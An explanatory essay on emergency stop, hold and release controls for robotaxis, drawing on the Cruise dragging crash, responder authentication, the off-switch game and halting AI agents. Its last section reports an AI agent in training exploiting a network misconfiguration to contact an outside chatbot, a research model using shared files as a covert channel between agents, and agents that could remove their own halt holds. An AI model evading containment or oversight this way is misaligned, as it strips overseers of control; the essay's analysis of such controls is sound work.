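A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it started moving again, because its software had wrongly registered a side impact and began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition.

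The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because one of its wheels was slipping against her body, which the software registered as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have continued for as much as 100 feet.

The emergency brake had stopped the car, but nothing kept it still afterwards. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November. Cruise wrote in the recall notice, which NHTSA quotes, that a car might try to pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary".

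The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, too soon for anyone outside the company to press a button. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. This kind of hold therefore has to be automatic. After hitting something it can't identify, a car should stay where it is until a person confirms that nobody is underneath. Koopman recommends at least a brief wait for remote assistance. In this case, a wait of several seconds would have let the assistants see the video before the car moved.

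Koopman suggests, without direct evidence, that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged designers to get cars out of the lane quickly. The incentive is real, though, and California's new penalties for long obstructions will strengthen it. Any rule that rewards an operator for clearing the road needs an exception for a car that has just hit someone.

Responders arrived about eight minutes after the crash and used the car's voice link to ask remote staff to keep the car in place while the crew freed the pedestrian. That worked, but the crew had to trust someone in Arizona whose screen they couldn't see.

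A factory worker who isolates a machine for repair puts a padlock on its switch and keeps the key, so nobody in the control room can restart it by mistake. An official could place a similar electronic hold on a robotaxi, and neither the software nor a remote assistant could lift it without that official or the commander at the scene. If a firefighter wanted the car held and a police officer wanted it moved, it would stay where it was until they had spoken to each other.

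The switch also needs a reliable log of every stop, hold and movement, which the regulator can obtain directly. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, one of the department's stated reasons was that the company had not disclosed the second movement at a meeting the morning after the crash. Direct access to a log would make such an omission much harder.

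### Controls on the car or over a network

A control on the car works without a phone signal or a wait on hold, while a remote control can reach a moving car and lets someone check who is asking. The best design uses both, but how much it relies on each should depend on the function.

The "stop" and "stay stopped" commands should always work locally, because a crew may need them immediately. Release is harder because, under Waymo's and Tesla's current procedures, a remote employee has to authorise it, so a network outage can leave an officer in the driver's seat of a car that won't move. A backup network would make this less common, but it wouldn't help in a tunnel or after a large earthquake.

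An operator could instead let the car verify a responder by itself. A dispatch centre might hold codes that change daily and that a car can check without a connection. A physical master key would be simpler, and American fire departments already carry such keys for lockboxes on buildings. But one lost key could expose every robotaxi in the city, whereas a stolen code would expire by the next day.

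Moving as directed raises the separate question of whether a car's software should be able to reject a route that a person has chosen. Smith calls this the "I'm sorry, Dave" question, after the computer in the film *2001* that refuses an astronaut's order. The software should reject a route if following it would hit someone. If the only objection is that the route goes the wrong way along a road the police have closed, the official's decision should prevail. Designers would need to separate these two reasons for refusal, or a car could refuse to break a routine traffic rule just as it would refuse to hit a pedestrian.

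### When hundreds of cars need releasing

Any function that needs a remote employee's time can fail when a whole fleet stops, for the same reason the queue for assistance grew during the blackout. Hiring more staff helps, but a design that needs fewer staff is more dependable.

A dispatcher could ask the operator for an area-wide release. The operator would send one command to every stopped car inside a boundary, and crews could then move those cars for an hour without calling anyone. The cars would need to receive the command before they lost their connection, or automatically let crews move them after a set time offline.

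Thieves could use the same hour, but a speed limit would remove most of the appeal. At 5 mph, a car takes about 14 seconds to travel 100 feet, which is fast enough to clear an intersection but too slow for an easy escape. The car could return to normal operation once the operator had checked it.

### Common controls and proper tests

Operators' instructions differ for nearly every urgent task, so a firefighter who knows one car can lose time on another. To fix this, companies need to put the stop and hold controls in the same place, use the same symbols and make each control do the same thing. The vehicles don't otherwise have to be identical.

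If every company uses the same design, someone who finds a way to misuse the control on one company's car can try it on all of them. This is a good reason to standardise what the control looks like and does while letting each company keep its own security codes.

Regulators would then have to test the controls with people who have never seen the vehicle. The tests should include a dead network, a flat 12-volt battery, a passenger who doesn't respond and a dummy under the car. It would be useful to measure the time from the crew's first attempt until the car is confirmed to be in the right state, since the time a company takes to answer the phone is only part of that.

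A few successful demonstrations don't show that a control is reliable. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 trials in a row without a failure. For a failure rate below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. Running that many trials is practical for a button on a test track, but a software update could invalidate the results, so operators should repeat at least a smaller set of tests after any update that affects the controls.

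### Solar panels and electric cars

Firefighters already use shutoffs on equipment that belongs to other people, such as rooftop solar panels. The panels generate electricity whenever light falls on them, so switching off the power to a house can leave the wires on its roof live.

The US National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt, has required a rapid shutdown function for solar systems on buildings since its 2014 edition. Later versions generally require the voltage to fall within 30 seconds to no more than 30 volts outside the array of panels and 80 volts inside it. On a house, the switch has to be outside, where a crew can reach it without phoning the company that installed the panels.

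The solar code specifies the result and lets manufacturers choose how to achieve it. California's 30-second rule for robotaxis covers only how quickly someone answers. A robotaxi standard modeled on the solar code might require the wheels to turn freely within 15 seconds of a valid request.

Electric cars have shutoffs too, like the one under the rear seat of Waymo's Jaguar. They disconnect the high-voltage battery, but it stays charged and can still burn. As with solar panels, the shutoff reduces one danger, and crews have to learn which dangers remain. Letting anyone at the scene disconnect the battery is sensible, because it would not help a thief drive the car away.

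Shutoffs for solar panels and batteries are a good model for stopping and powering down a robotaxi, but a poor one for releasing it. Lower voltage is almost always safer for a firefighter, whereas keeping a car stationary may be the safest option or may block an ambulance. Pranks are also a greater risk with robotaxis, because stopping one may trap a passenger, while shutting down solar panels only deprives the owner of some electricity.

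### Keeping the wrong people out

While Cruise and its rival Argo AI were still operating, the consultancy Guidehouse Insights noted that each company had its own way of letting emergency crews in. It warned that secure authentication was necessary to stop people from posing as responders.

The California statute on GovBuddy doesn't say how an operator should verify a caller, and operators have their own methods. Waymo asks for the caller's name and agency, and Tesla checks the caller's badge. A caller can invent a name or buy a fake badge, so neither check would stop a determined impostor.

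A request that comes through the 911 centre is harder to fake, but not impossible. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, describes false reports and spoofing aimed at the centres, and notes that local control and funding make consistent defences difficult. The car's cameras offer a second check, because an impostor who fooled a dispatcher would still struggle to fake a fire engine and a fire at the scene.

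The right amount of checking depends on what the caller wants the car to do.

Anyone can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, so a public stop button would give vandals little new power. An operator should usually stop the car when asked and check the caller afterwards. If stopping would be dangerous, as in a freeway lane or on a railway crossing, the car should continue to the nearest safe place first.

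**Staying stopped.** A button that keeps the car stopped gives a harasser much more power, because the car can't leave when the way is clear. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, July 2026) describes a vandalism incident that left a Waymo passenger helpless and in grave danger. An outside button that held the car indefinitely could make such an attack worse. If the person pressing it is unverified, the hold might last 30 seconds while a remote assistant looks through the cameras and speaks to the passenger, and the assistant could then extend or cancel it. The automatic hold after a collision would be separate, so a passer-by's button wouldn't be the only protection for someone under the car.

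**Releasing.** The check should normally come before the release, but a long check can do more harm than the thefts it prevents. On the earlier assumption that a minute of ambulance delay does about $1,370 of harm on average, a 30-second check does about $685 of harm. If a stolen robotaxi would cost its owner $100,000, the check is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one theft in about every 150 requests. This probably overstates the check's benefit, since an operator can track a stolen car and shut it down. When the cameras show an ambulance waiting behind the car, the employee should release the car almost at once.

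When an operator receives a geofencing message closing an area, it should obey the message and then phone the agency to confirm it. A false message would be a nuisance, sending robotaxis on detours and perhaps stranding some riders, but ignoring a genuine one could put cars in the middle of a fire scene. Confirmation is easier if the agency has registered beforehand, because the operator will know which number to call.

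### Limits on the police

Real officers can also make illegitimate requests. An officer who can stop any robotaxi could use that power to question a passenger without a good reason, and a closure meant for emergencies could keep people from leaving a protest.

During the early testing of driverless cars, San Francisco's police department told its officers not to pull one over without a legitimate law enforcement purpose, and not to open one except in an emergency. It also warned them that the cars recorded audio and video of every interaction.

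Emergency controls should give officials power over a robotaxi but not over its occupants. Moving the car away from a hydrant doesn't require the passenger's name, destination or cabin video, and an officer who wants those should have to use the normal legal process. A command to move the car should also cover only a short distance, because otherwise police could use it to deliver a passenger to a station.

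The operator should log who used each control and why, and tell the passenger what is happening. These precautions would not slow down a crew at a fire, because most of the scrutiny would come afterwards.

### Waymo's case for keeping takeover as a fallback

Waymo accepts manual takeover but doesn't want it to be the default. According to the statement Landymore quotes, the company would rather have the car leave the lane by itself "when appropriate and able".

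This order of preference is reasonable. If the software can clear the street, nobody has to leave a patient or learn unfamiliar controls. Keeping takeovers rare also limits opportunities for theft.

But a fallback that is rarely used can still be quick to use. At the March hearing, however, when a Waymo manager talked about training 1,000 of San Francisco's responders online, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood replied that the company still seemed to expect them to do roadside assistance and was only offering to train them better for it. Better controls alone would not resolve his objection, because they would make it easier for the company to rely on free public labour. They have to come with a duty for the company to send its own people.

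The Cruise collision also shows how much depends on the word "appropriate", because the Cruise car was trying to pull out of the lane by itself. Waymo's preference makes sense for a car stuck at a cone, but after a collision the default should be to stay put. In either case, an officer who asks for manual control should not have to wait until the software has tried every other option.

### The off-switch game

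Computer scientists Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a simpler version of this problem in *The Off-Switch Game*. They asked when a machine that tries to benefit a person has a reason to let that person switch it off.

In their model, a robot is considering an action but isn't sure how much the person would value it. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it continue or presses the off switch. Let U be the action's value to the person, with the value of being off set at zero, and let π(U) be the probability that the person lets the robot continue. The robot's incentive to wait is then

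Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. The formula compares the value of waiting with the better of the two alternatives.

If the person always makes the right choice, Δ is never negative. The person allows good actions and stops bad ones, so the robot loses nothing by waiting. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, it expects to gain by waiting. But if the person's choice is unrelated to the action's value, waiting can't beat the better of the robot's other two options, which are acting immediately and switching itself off.

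Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do, while the toddler doesn't, so a big red off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the general point that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

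### When a stranger holds the switch

Suppose a robotaxi could drive past an emergency scene, with an 80% chance of being useful (+10) and a 20% chance of doing serious harm (−100). Driving on without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12 on average.

Now suppose the car asks a person who judges correctly 95% of the time. Useful trips that the person allows add 0.8 × 0.95 × 10, or 7.6. Harmful trips that the person mistakenly allows subtract 0.2 × 0.05 × 100, or 1. If stopping has a value of 0, asking is worth 6.6. If the person is right only 60% of the time, asking is worth −3.2, which is worse than stopping.

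However, if the stopped car blocks an ambulance, each press of the switch takes 20 off the total. The well-informed person presses it 23% of the time, which takes off 4.6 on average, while the poorly informed person presses it 44% of the time, which takes off 8.8.

| Choice | Stopping costs nothing | Stopping blocks an ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on without asking | −12 | −12 |
| Stop without asking | 0 | −20 |
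| Ask someone who is right 95% of the time | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Ask someone who is right 60% of the time | −3.2 | −12 |

When an ambulance is waiting, asking the poorly informed person adds nothing, because it has the same value as driving on. Asking the well-informed person becomes more valuable, improving on the best alternative by 14 points, compared with 6.6 when stopping carries no penalty.

This is a reason to tell responders what the car is about to do, since a stranger can't sensibly approve or stop a movement they don't know about. If the car announced "moving forward 20 feet" and waited a few seconds, a firefighter who could see a hose in the way would be much closer to the 95% case. The software may still have better information about traffic around the corner, so it would be reasonable to rely on it for an approaching truck and on the crew for people and hazards beside the car.

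Giving the switch better functions also helps. If the crew could make the car pull aside instead of stopping dead, and this reduced the cost of a press from 20 to 2, the value of asking the well-informed person would rise from 2.0 to about 6.1.

A vandal is more like the lightning strike, because a vandal who presses the switch whatever the car is doing gives no information about whether it should stop. A car that asks such a person before acting will always be stopped, which loses nothing on an empty street but loses 20 points in front of an ambulance. Verification matters because it separates vandals from people whose choice is informative.

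The model leaves out conflicts of interest because it has only one person, whom the robot tries to benefit. On a real street, the ambulance crew wants to get past, the passenger wants to get home and the operator wants its car back undamaged. Whose interests count in an emergency is a matter for law, and a robotaxi's designers shouldn't settle it alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn designers that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one isn't much use. Robotaxis have failed in both ways. The Cruise car moved without waiting for anyone's judgement. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars asked for confirmation so often that the staff couldn't keep up.

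The researchers acknowledge that in their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of new information. A robot with other sources might do better by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding. A car with a dozen cameras has plenty of other sources, but they can mislead it. Koopman found that the Cruise pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, yet the software still didn't recognise that she was there. A crew's hold should therefore physically prevent the car from driving, rather than depend on the software calculating that it ought to obey.

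### Software agents

People outside the company may also have to deal with a malfunctioning software agent. This is an AI program that carries out tasks on computers, such as writing code or sending messages, with little supervision.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the AI company's safeguards, including a way to stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the central system behind it also stops output if the system itself goes down. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system stops output by refusing the job's next request to the model. Most of the 35 seconds is spent waiting for stored permissions to expire. The system covers research on the company's most advanced models, while public services have separate arrangements.

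Deciding to shut down a system, like deciding to close a street, can take far longer than doing it. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

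OpenAI's staff give the halt order, but an outsider whose website an agent is disrupting would first have to work out whom to call. A robotaxi has a company name on its side and a licence plate, and one operator usually controls both the software and the car. With an agent, one company may have built the model, another may be running it and a third may own the computers. If the model's weights are public, its developer may be unable to stop a copy. The nearest equivalent of a phone number on a robotaxi's door would be an identifier in the agent's requests that led to someone able to halt it.

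That person would also need to know what the agent had left unfinished. Stopping the agent doesn't recall an email it has sent, complete a half-finished payment or close an account it has opened. In July, an OpenAI research model wrote files to an internal software service and used them as a message board between agents that were supposed to be separate, 日本時事新聞 reported. Refusing the model's next request would not have deleted those files. An outsider may need the operator to reverse or finish some of the agent's actions, much as a fire crew needs a stopped car moved out of the road.

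The comparison fails in two other ways. Stopping automatically when the control system breaks is a good default for a research job, which can usually wait, but it was a bad one in Wuhan, where about 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic. A crew can also see that a car has stopped, while an outsider may not know whether another copy of an agent is still running.

Robotaxi incidents also offer little evidence about machines that resist being switched off, the original concern behind the off-switch game. In the incidents on record, crews struggled with cars that stopped too readily, misread a scene or needed a remote employee's permission to move. None of the cars appears to have disabled a switch to protect its goal. A padlock-style hold would prevent an ordinary robotaxi from driving off, but a software agent that could change its own permissions might be able to remove the equivalent hold. The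 people responsible for halting the agent would need to keep the hold on a system it can't reach.
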